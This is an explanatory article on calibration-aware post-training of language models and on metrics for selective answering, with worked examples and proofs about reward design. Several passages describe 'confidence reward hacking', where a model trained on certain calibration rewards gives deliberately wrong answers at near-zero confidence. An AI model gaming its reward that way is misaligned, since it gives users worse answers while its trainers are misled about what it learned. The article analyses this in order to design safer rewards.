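# Does calibration-aware post-training cost task accuracy?

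## What calibration-aware post-training is, and what it could cost

Calibration-aware post-training methods train a language model to state how likely its answers are to be right, or to decline questions when it is unsure. The usual way of training models to reason helps them get more questions right, but as a side effect they state their wrong answers about as confidently as their right ones. Calibration-aware methods are meant to correct this. Researchers disagree about whether they make a model worse at answering questions, partly because "worse" can mean several things.

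### Post-training, RLVR and GRPO

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pre-trained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a series of calendar entries. Developers then use post-training to make the model useful. Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, where the model learns from example answers; preference tuning, where it learns which answers people prefer; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the newest of the three.

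In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and receives a score for it (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In preference tuning, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), replaced the reward model with a program that checks answers. The program gives a fixed reward, usually 1, for an answer it verifies as correct and 0 for anything else. Mathematics suits this method well because a program can compare a final answer with the known solution.

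A common way to turn such rewards into training updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in the original runs. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Say the group has eight answers and one is right. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer scores +2.65 and each of the other seven scores −0.38. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score is zero and the question contributes nothing. For this reason, Lambert reports, many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time.

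### Why a 1/0 reward makes guessing pay

If one of those seven failures was "I don't know", it scores −0.38, the same as a confident error, and training makes it rarer. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, and declining earns 0, so even a very bad guess is worth making. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response on a test with right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. OpenAI's blog post on the same work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where naming any date has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring and admitting ignorance has none. The proof concerns benchmarks, but the RLVR reward has the same form, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of RLVR in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

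The 1/0 reward also leaves the model's confidence uncorrected, since a lucky guess and a well-founded answer receive the same reward. It does more harm to the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that repeated updates keep moving probability towards whatever earned even a slight advantage, until the model is close to certain. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, claim that the optimum puts all probability on a single correct response. That is a little too strong, because any mixture of correct responses would receive the same reward. Still, training towards either optimum will make the model nearly certain on its training questions, and this near-certainty can carry over to new questions that it gets wrong.

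### How researchers measure calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Confidence can be verbalized, as when the model writes "70%" beside its answer, or researchers can compute it from token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each word or piece of a word as it writes.

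Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and average the bins' gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 right (70%), and gives 50 more at 60% confidence and gets 30 right (60%). The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

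The Brier score can be computed for a single answer, as the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers have confidences of 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 40%, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

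Describing a model takes more than one of these metrics. A model that gets 60% of questions right and assigns 60% confidence to every answer has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence can't be used to pick out the errors. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged.

In experiments by Damani and colleagues, an ordinary RLVR model was almost as overconfident as possible. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, it got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores, with an ECE equal to its error rate.

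It is less clear whether RLVR makes calibration worse or just leaves it bad. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with GRPO, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In Damani and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar tasks, the base model had an ECE of 0.40 and the RLVR model 0.46. On HotpotQA itself, though, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, and a GRPO run by Xie and colleagues lowered it from 0.163 to 0.135. Accuracy rose in both cases, and when confidence is already near its maximum, more correct answers narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy without any improvement in the confidence. Xie and colleagues interpret their own result this way.

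### Three kinds of calibration-aware training

The most direct remedy is to have the model state a numerical confidence with its answer (verbalized confidence) and make the reward depend on both. RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), from Damani and colleagues, adds a Brier-score term to the 1/0 reward for correctness. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such rewards as two functions of the stated confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong answers.

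Calibration training can reduce accuracy if a badly chosen reward favors wrong answers. When the Brier score is the whole reward, a model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right does best to state 60% confidence, which gives an expected penalty of 0.24. The model can avoid the penalty entirely by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can arise in training on practical datasets.

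Other methods act on confidence computed from token probabilities. The simplest measure is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For open-ended questions, Xie and colleagues instead ask the model whether its answer is correct, then divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Damani and colleagues observed that computing confidence from the answer's own tokens works poorly for reasoning models, because the model has usually committed to an answer in its reasoning before it writes it out.

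CCGSPG, one of the methods Ma and colleagues tested, changes the GRPO objective according to token-based confidence. Xie and colleagues keep reinforcement learning unchanged and follow it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give high probability to the correct label or to its own correct solutions. Across seven benchmarks, this cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0%. Accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5% on TriviaQA without supporting documents, which tests remembered facts. The training data covered all seven benchmarks, so much of the average gain may come from practice on the tasks. Plain GRPO on the same data reached an average accuracy of 80.6%.

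Abstention rewards score "I don't know" separately from right and wrong answers. In the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1−*t*), where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it earns *p* − (1−*p*)·*t*/(1−*t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. An error loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. The paper prints 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. Other researchers have since built training rewards on the same scheme.

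Abstention rewards and confidence rewards are closely related. One can treat a stated confidence of 70% as a decision to answer at every threshold below 70% and to decline at every threshold above it. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the abstention rewards over all thresholds in this way yields a confidence reward without the hacking problem. In use, though, a model trained on confidence rewards still answers everything and users can set a cut-off afterwards, whereas a model trained to abstain applies a cut-off itself.

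### Four meanings of a cost in accuracy

Raw accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right when it must answer every one. If calibration training lowers it, the model has lost some ability to solve the task. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and it can fall with no loss of ability. The correct-answer rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions asked, including those the model declines to answer. Selective accuracy is the share of answered questions that are right, and multiplying it by coverage gives the correct-answer rate. A model can raise its selective accuracy by answering only easy questions, so a fair comparison requires equal coverage.

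A published "accuracy" figure may be any of several of these measures. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so their accuracy figure for a model that declines questions is a correct-answer rate.

Imagine two models that face the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them; model B, after calibration-aware training, declines 30.

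| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 56 |
| Wrong | 40 | 14 |
| Declined | 0 | 30 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Correct-answer rate | 60% | 56% |
| Selective accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Raw accuracy | 60% | unknown |

On a standard leaderboard B is four points worse. The only way to find out whether it has lost any ability is to make it answer the 30 questions it declined. If it got 4 right, its raw accuracy would be 60%, and training would only have made it decline questions it was likely to get wrong. If it got none right, it would have lost four points of raw accuracy. If it got 10 right, it would be the better model by six points, despite its lower leaderboard score.

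B's 80% selective accuracy does not show that B is better either, because A also answered the questions that B skipped. The two can be compared at equal coverage by dropping the 30 answers in which A has least confidence. If A's confidence is unrelated to correctness, about 18 of those will be right and 12 wrong, and A's accuracy will stay at about 60% on the remaining 70. If 4 are right and 26 wrong, A also gets 56 out of 70, so a user could match B's performance by applying a confidence threshold to A. If A's confidence ranks every wrong answer below every right one, all 30 will be wrong and A will reach 86%. A risk-coverage curve extends this comparison to every level of coverage.

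Whether A or B is better also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. B gives 4 fewer right answers than A and 26 fewer wrong ones, so B is better if a wrong answer does more than about 0.15 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A is better for a quiz with no penalty for errors, but probably not for any medical or legal use.

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer model had slightly lower accuracy and made far fewer errors, but because these are different models, the figures cannot isolate the effect of any one training method.

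### The conflict in the reports

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR keeps the accuracy of ordinary RLVR, and a news release about their work, MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, describes the fix as coming "without giving up any accuracy". Their one clear exception is a variant with a supervised warm-up, which did worse on unfamiliar tasks. Ma and colleagues trained models with RLCR and with CCGSPG and found both noticeably less accurate than plain GRPO. They think the loss is inherent because, by their analysis, the update that raises an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with the update that improves its calibration. Tan and colleagues accept that training for calibration alone may reduce accuracy, but argue that a well-designed combined reward gives the model no incentive to answer badly. Work on abstention adds reports of models that answer fewer questions.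 Separating coverage from raw accuracy helps with those reports, but it does not reconcile Damani and colleagues with Ma and colleagues, since neither RLCR nor CCGSPG rewards a model for declining to answer and both groups measured accuracy over all the questions.

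## How risk-coverage curves and selective accuracy are computed and compared

Comparing two models at equal coverage is the standard method in selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) cites C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* for the basic idea. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener described the trade-off between error and rejection as a risk-coverage curve in 2010. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the curve to deep image classifiers, and researchers now use the same definitions for language models.

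### From a threshold to a curve

The method needs a model that answers every question and gives a confidence for each answer. The user chooses a threshold, accepts every answer with confidence at or above it, and declines the rest. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, or one minus selective accuracy. Lowering the threshold and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The user accepts every answer at the right-hand end of the curve, so the risk there is one minus raw accuracy.

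In practice, one sorts the *N* answers from most to least confident and works down the list. Let *e*(*k*) be the number of wrong answers among the first *k*. Accepting those *k* answers gives a coverage of *k*/*N* and a selective risk of *e*(*k*)/*k*. The common measures all come from these counts:

- Accuracy at a fixed abstention rate *a* is 1 − *e*(*k*)/*k*, where *k* = (1 − *a*)*N*.
- C@r, coverage at risk *r*, is the largest *k*/*N* for which *e*(*k*)/*k* is at most *r*.
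- AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average of *e*(*k*)/*k* over all *k* from 1 to *N*. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed it as a score for confidence estimates.

Accuracy at a fixed abstention rate suits a user who knows how many questions can go to a human, and C@r suits one who knows what error rate is tolerable. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls these the bounded-abstention and bounded-improvement problems. Both use the same curve, the first to find the risk at a chosen coverage and the second to find the coverage at a chosen risk.

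### Ten answers from two models

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions. Each row of the table adds the model's next most confident answer to those already accepted.

| Coverage | Model 1's next answer | Model 1's selective risk | Model 2's next answer | Model 2's selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0% | wrong | 100% |
| 20% | right | 0% | right | 50% |
| 30% | right | 0% | right | 33.3% |
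| 40% | wrong | 25% | right | 25% |
| 50% | right | 20% | right | 20% |
| 60% | right | 16.7% | wrong | 33.3% |
| 70% | wrong | 28.6% | right | 28.6% |
| 80% | right | 25% | right | 25% |
| 90% | wrong | 33.3% | wrong | 33.3% |
| 100% | wrong | 40% | right | 30% |

Model 2 has the higher raw accuracy, 70% against 60%. At 30% abstention, both models get five of seven answers right (71.4%). C@20% is 60% for Model 1 and 50% for Model 2. Averaging each risk column gives an AURC, where lower is better, of 0.189 for Model 1 and 0.379 for Model 2, so Model 1's is about half as large.

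The curves cross. Model 1 has lower risk at 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% coverage, Model 2 has lower risk at 100%, and they tie everywhere else. Model 2 is therefore the better choice for a user who needs every question answered, while Model 1 is better for one who can hand seven out of ten questions to a human, because its three most confident answers are all correct.

Model 1's risk reaches 25% at 40% coverage, then falls to 16.7% at 60%. C@20% is the largest coverage that meets the 20% risk limit, so it is 60% here. A program that stopped as soon as risk exceeded 20% would incorrectly report 30%. The curve is usually smoother on large test sets, but risk can still fall as coverage increases.

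### What accuracy, fixed abstention and C@r each hide

Raw accuracy doesn't measure whether a user could pick out the errors. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) tested models that answer questions about images. The best models had over 70% accuracy, but when the researchers used the models' own probabilities as confidence, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions at a 1% risk limit. With a perfect confidence ranking, they could have answered about 70%.

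Accuracy at a fixed abstention rate describes one point on the curve. In the example, the models are equally accurate at 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 60% abstention, but Model 1 is far ahead at 40%. The choice of rate can change the result, so researchers should base it on the intended use or report accuracy at several rates.

C@r has the same weakness. At a 20% risk limit Model 1 covers more (60% against 50%), but at a 30% limit Model 2 covers more (100% against 80%). At strict limits C@r also depends heavily on the few most confident answers. If the most confident answer is wrong, at least 19 right answers have to follow before the risk falls to 5%, and at least 99 before it falls to 1%. A C@1% of zero may mean that the confidences are useless, or that the answer key is wrong for one test question.

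For a published C@r, too, researchers usually find the best threshold using the test answers themselves. That is reasonable for comparing confidence estimates, but somebody deploying the model has to fix the threshold beforehand. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure for this sorts a labelled sample by confidence and runs a binary search for the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate under a target. At each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted answers and computes an upper bound on the true error rate, which holds with a chosen probability. It lowers the threshold when the bound is under the target and raises it otherwise. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% probability. Of about 5,000 held-out images, 78.6% passed the resulting threshold, and the error rate on those was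 0.92%.

The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the labelled sample. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, warn that a threshold chosen for a certain risk does not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of data. A high C@r on unfamiliar questions therefore shows that a suitable threshold exists, but not that a user could have found it.

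### AURC and attempts to separate ranking from accuracy

AURC covers the whole curve, but it depends on both accuracy and how well the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones. A model with 90% accuracy and random confidences has an expected AURC of 0.10. That is better than Model 1's 0.189, even though Model 1's confidences are informative (its AUROC is 0.83).

This mixing can hide a loss of accuracy from calibration-aware training. If Model 2 were a model before such training and Model 1 the same model afterwards, AURC would have halved while raw accuracy fell by ten points. Readers of a paper that reported only AURC would see the improvement but not the drop in accuracy.

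Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of accuracy. Geifman and colleagues subtract the lowest AURC possible for the same set of answers, which comes from ranking every right answer above every wrong one. For an error rate *r* on a large test set, this minimum is about *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*). With only ten answers, an exact calculation is better. Model 1's best possible order has six right answers and then four wrong ones, so the risk is 0 for the first six answers and then 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, which gives an AURC of 0.113. Its excess AURC is therefore 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076. For Model 2, the minimum is 0.065 and the excess is 0.314.

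Subtracting the optimal AURC doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Random confidences have an expected AURC equal to the error rate *r*, so by the approximation their excess AURC is −(1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*). This is 0.095 for a model with 10% errors and 0.306 for one with 40% errors, so the less accurate model's score is about three times as bad even though both models' confidences are equally useless. A fall in accuracy during training would therefore tend to raise excess AURC even if the confidences ranked answers equally well.

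*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) addresses this by dividing excess AURC by the value that random confidences would give. A perfect ranking then scores 0 and a random one scores 1, whatever the model's accuracy. Model 1 scores 0.26. Model 2 scores 1.33, which is worse than random, mostly because its most confident answer is wrong.

### The generalized-risk area

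In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to the weight that AURC and measures derived from it give to such errors. Selective risk divides by the number of accepted answers, which is small at the left of the curve, so a wrong answer at the top of the list produces a risk of 100%, then 50%, then 33% if the next two are correct. In the example, Model 2's first answer alone accounts for 0.293 of its AURC of 0.379. Swapping its two most confident answers would reduce the AURC to 0.279.

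Their alternative divides by all *N* questions. This generalized risk, *e*(*k*)/*N*, is the share of all questions whose answers are accepted but wrong. Its average over all *k* is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. An error at position *t* in the list adds (*N* − *t* + 1)/*N*² to AUGRC. (The paper's appendix prints *N* − *t* − 1, which would give an error in last place a negative weight.) With ten answers, an error at the top therefore counts 10 times as much as one at the bottom, compared with 29 times in AURC. Model 1's AUGRC is 0.14 and Model 2's is 0.17, a much smaller gap than before.

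AUGRC also has a simple relation to accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

The formula treats the curve as continuous, so for only ten answers it gives slightly lower values, 0.12 and 0.155. It also ensures that AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same, which is not true of AURC. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found one method with both higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. That method made 446 errors, and a few confident ones were mostly responsible for its worse AURC. The images in those confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Across six image datasets and 13 ways of computing confidence, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

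Whether AURC's extra weight on confident errors is a flaw depends on the use. Rodriguez and Rohrbach compare two sets of four answers, each ranked from most to least confident. The first set is right, wrong, wrong, right, and the second is wrong, right, right, wrong. Accuracy and AUROC are 50% for both sets. AURC is 0.417 for the first and 0.583 for the second, while AUGRC is 0.3125 for both. Someone who accepts only the most confident answer gets a right answer from the first set and a wrong one from the second. AUGRC does not reflect this difference, which is what matters to users with a strict risk limit. AUGRC is the better choice for comparing methods in general, especially where some test answers may be mislabelled. For strict limits, C@r at the relevant risk is a more direct measure than AURC or AUGRC.

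Averaging over the whole curve also includes levels of coverage that nobody would use. Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over only the relevant levels when those are known.

AUGRC still combines accuracy with ranking, by design. If training lowers a model's accuracy from 70% to 65% and raises its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.80, the formula gives an improvement in AUGRC from 0.129 to 0.107. A rise in AUROC to just over 0.70 would have been enough to offset the five-point loss in accuracy. Because no area under a curve can establish that training left accuracy intact, a paper has to report raw accuracy separately, with AUROC beside it to isolate the ranking.

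### Rescaled confidences

Like AUROC, the risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the answers, so rescaling the confidences without changing that order leaves the curve unchanged, but it can change ECE a great deal. Suppose Model 1's confidences run from 99% down to 90% in steps of one point, and 60% of its answers are right. The average confidence is 94.5%, so with bins ten points wide the ECE is 0.345. If the confidences instead ran from 60.9% down to 60.0% in steps of 0.1 points, the ECE would be 0.0045, while Model 1's C@r, AURC and every figure in its column of the table would stay the same.

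Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* that ECE also depends on the bins. With bins one point wide, Model 1's original confidences would have an ECE of 0.395.

Developers can do such rescaling after training. Rodriguez and Rohrbach fit a function with two parameters to 500 or 1,000 labelled examples, requiring a positive slope so that the order of the confidences stays the same. If calibration-aware training lowers ECE but leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, a simple adjustment like this might have achieved much the same without any risk to accuracy. But the adjustment needs labelled examples and may fit badly on unfamiliar questions, so a training method that gives well-calibrated confidences on new tasks would still be useful.

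### Tied confidences

Language models often state round numbers, so many answers share the same confidence, and a threshold accepts either all of those answers or none. Suppose Model 1 gave its first seven answers a confidence of 90% and the other three 60%. The user could then accept seven answers at a risk of 28.6%, or all ten at 40%. C@20% would fall from 60% to zero, although the model gives the same answers as before and doesn't reverse the order of any two.

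Rodriguez and Rohrbach examined a model trained with ordinary RLVR on a set of mathematics problems and found that it stated only four confidence values. Every group of answers that a threshold could select had an error rate between 33.8% and 35.7%, so coverage was zero at every risk limit they tried, up to 30%. Their own training method includes a reward for more varied confidence values.

If software happens to sort tied answers with the right ones first, a model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer will appear to rank its answers perfectly. Rodriguez and Rohrbach accept tied answers together and do not use correctness to break ties. With the tied confidences above, giving each answer the risk of its whole group raises Model 1's AURC from 0.189 to 0.32, so papers that treat ties differently may report different AURCs for identical outputs.

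Breaking ties at random gives a fair estimate of accuracy at a coverage that no threshold reaches. To accept eight answers in the tied example, the user takes the first seven and picks one of the last three at random. One of those three is right, so the user can expect 5⅓ right answers out of eight, a selective accuracy of 66.7%. Random choice also lets a developer reach the exact coverage in deployment, though it declines some tied answers regardless of their quality.

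### A model that abstains in words

Testing a model that writes "I don't know" gives one coverage and one selective accuracy, which is a single point instead of a curve. For example, if Model 3 declines three of the ten questions and gets six of the other seven right, its coverage is 70% and its selective accuracy is 85.7%.

As with models A and B, the fair comparison is at equal coverage. Models 1 and 2 both get five of their seven most confident answers right (71.4%), so Model 3 is better. The models can also be compared at equal risk, using Model 3's risk of 14.3%. Model 1 can keep its risk that low only by answering 30% of the questions, and Model 2 can't at any coverage. If Model 3 had got five of its seven answers right, its point would have been on both curves.

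Each model should choose which questions to decline. Scoring Model 1 on the seven questions that Model 3 answered shows which model answers those questions better, but it does not use Model 1's confidences. Both calculations can be informative as long as the paper states which one it used.

Model 3's raw accuracy is unknown, like model B's. Its AURC cannot be computed because the test has no results above 70% coverage. Researchers could get the part of the curve below 70% by asking the model for a confidence with each answer, and the rest by requiring it to answer every question. If a model is trained to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt, they could also get several points on the curve by repeating the test at different thresholds.

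If a model answers seven out of ten test questions, one more correct answer raises its selective accuracy from 71.4% to 85.7%. Realistic tests are larger, but the sample shrinks when a model declines to answer questions. With 700 answered questions and a selective accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for each model, so a two-point difference between models could easily be due to chance.

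### Choosing a point by the cost of an error

When two curves cross, a user still needs some way to choose between them. One way is to put a price on errors. Let a right answer be worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ. The average value per question is then

value = coverage × (selective accuracy − λ × selective risk)

This is the Effective Reliability score of Whitehead and colleagues, apart from an allowance for partly correct answers. They calculated it with penalties of 1, 10 and 100. It applies to models with confidences, models that abstain in words and models that always answer. For a model with confidences, the user calculates the score at each point on the curve and picks the highest. The table shows the results for the three models, with the number of questions answered in brackets.

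| λ | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 (8) | 0.64 (10) | 0.58 (7) |
| 0.8 | 0.44 (8) | 0.46 (10) | 0.52 (7) |
| 1.5 | 0.35 (6) | 0.30 (8) | 0.45 (7) |
| 5 | 0.30 (3) | 0.00 (0) | 0.10 (7) |

As errors become more harmful, the best point on each curve moves left. Models 1 and 2 do equally well at λ = 1, where an error does as much harm as a right answer does good. Model 2 is better below that value and Model 1 is better above it. Model 3 beats both for any λ between 0.5 and 3. Outside that range it loses because its cut-off is fixed, so it declines too often when λ is low and answers too often when λ is high.

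The rule can also be used to check claims about real curves. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports results for 300 questions about videos at five thresholds. At a threshold of zero, coverage was 98.7% and risk was 23.6%. At a threshold of 0.71, coverage was 63.7% and risk was 9.4%. The paper describes this change as a substantial gain in reliability for a modest sacrifice. The published percentages imply the following counts.

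| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Best of the five when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226 | 70 | never |
| 0.54 | 226 | 66 | below 1.1 |
| 0.71 | 173 | 18 | never |
| 0.83 | 172 | 17 | 1.1 to 7.6 |
| 0.92 | 51 | 1 | 7.6 to 51 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 removed 52 wrong answers and 53 right ones, so it helps only if a wrong answer does at least slightly more harm than a right answer does good. Raising it to 0.54 removed four wrong answers and no right ones, which helps at any positive λ. If λ is above 51, declining everything is better than using any of the five thresholds. The cutoff of 51 is fragile because it depends on a single wrong answer among 52 answers.

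Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred risk limits to penalties because meaningful penalties are often hard to set. Their example is an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where each kind of mistake would need its own penalty. Whitehead and colleagues think that in some settings a penalty for each error is easier to state than an acceptable error rate. Both approaches require a judgement about harm, though a paper can show which model is best at each λ in a range instead of choosing one value. The rule also treats all errors as equally harmful and gives abstention no penalty. If a human has to deal with each declined question, the score should also subtract a penalty for abstaining, which favors higher coverage.

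As with C@r, choosing the best threshold from the test answers overstates the model's performance. Whitehead and colleagues choose it on separate validation data and then apply it to the test set. If the model is calibrated, a user can calculate the threshold without labelled examples, even on a new task. The value rule is the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues with λ = *t*/(1 − *t*), so the best threshold is *t* = λ/(1 + λ), or 75% when λ is 3. A badly calibrated model might rank its answers equally well, but its best threshold could be 97% or 40%, and the user would need labelled examples to find it.

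## What the proofs say about accuracy under confidence rewards

Proofs can partly answer whether confidence rewards reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues prove that the RLCR reward is highest when a model gives its best answer and states its confidence honestly. Ma and colleagues offer a proof that accuracy and calibration pull training in opposite directions. These results are less contradictory than they sound, because the first describes the point where training should end and the second describes a single step on the way there.

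### The RLCR reward

For an answer given with confidence *c*, the RLCR reward is

reward = correctness − (*c* − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*c*². At 90% confidence these are 0.99 and −0.81, and at 10% confidence they are 0.19 and −0.01.

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

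*p* × [1 − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *c*² = 2*pc* − *c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

Both halves of Damani and colleagues' Theorem 1 follow from the last expression. The term (*c* − *p*)² is zero when the stated confidence equals *p* and positive otherwise, so stating confidence *p* maximizes the expected reward for any answer. That maximum is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has at most 0.09.

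### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Without the correctness term, the expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)², so honest confidence (*c* = *p*) earns −*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero at both *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, so the Brier score alone allows confidence reward hacking, in which a model gets the maximum reward by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Even a model with a 90% chance of being right would score higher this way, since answering honestly earns it −0.09 on average. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero.

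Even with an added reward for correctness, some confidence scores can favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest attempt. The logarithmic score gives ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. With 1 point added for correctness, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence close to zero scores almost 0.

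The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. A right answer given with 1% confidence loses 4.6 points but gains only 1 for being right, while a wrong answer with the same confidence loses only 0.01. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule is safe if, at every confidence *c*, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for correctness. (Their printed derivation contains sign errors, but correcting them gives the same condition.) For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − *c*)² − *c*² = 1 − 2*c*, which is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness is enough. No fixed reward is enough for the logarithmic score, because the difference grows without limit as *c* approaches zero.

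### A general condition

Tan and colleagues extend this result to any reward that pays *f*(*c*) for a right answer and *g*(*c*) for a wrong one. Writing *f*′ and *g*′ for the slopes of these functions, and 0⁺ for a confidence just above zero, they show that a reward is free of confidence reward hacking exactly when

*f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*)/*c* = *h*(*c*) ≤ 0 for every *c* between 0 and 1, and *f*(0⁺) ≥ *g*(0⁺)

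The equality is needed for honest confidence to earn the highest expected reward. The expected reward is *p f*(*c*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*c*), and for this to peak at *c* = *p*, its slope there must be zero. So *p f*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*′(*p*) = 0, which rearranges into the equality. When the equality holds, the slope of the expected reward at any confidence *c* is (*c* − *p*) *h*(*c*). If *h* is negative, the expected reward rises as *c* approaches *p* from either side, so honest confidence is the only best choice. If *h* is zero, as it is for the plain 1/0 reward, every confidence earns the same expected reward.

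The condition *f*(0⁺) ≥ *g*(0⁺) rewards effort to answer correctly by ensuring that every right answer earns at least as much as every wrong one, whatever their confidences. Because *h* is never positive, the reward for a right answer never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer never rises. Comparing the two rewards at the lowest confidence is therefore enough, since a right answer earns least there and a wrong one earns most.

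For RLCR, *f*′(*c*) = 2(1 − *c*) and *g*′(*c*) = −2*c*, so *h* = −2 everywhere. At zero confidence, *f* and *g* are both 0, so RLCR only just satisfies the condition. Multiplying the Brier term by *k* changes *f*(0⁺) to 1 − *k* but leaves *g*(0⁺) at 0, so the condition fails for any *k* above 1.

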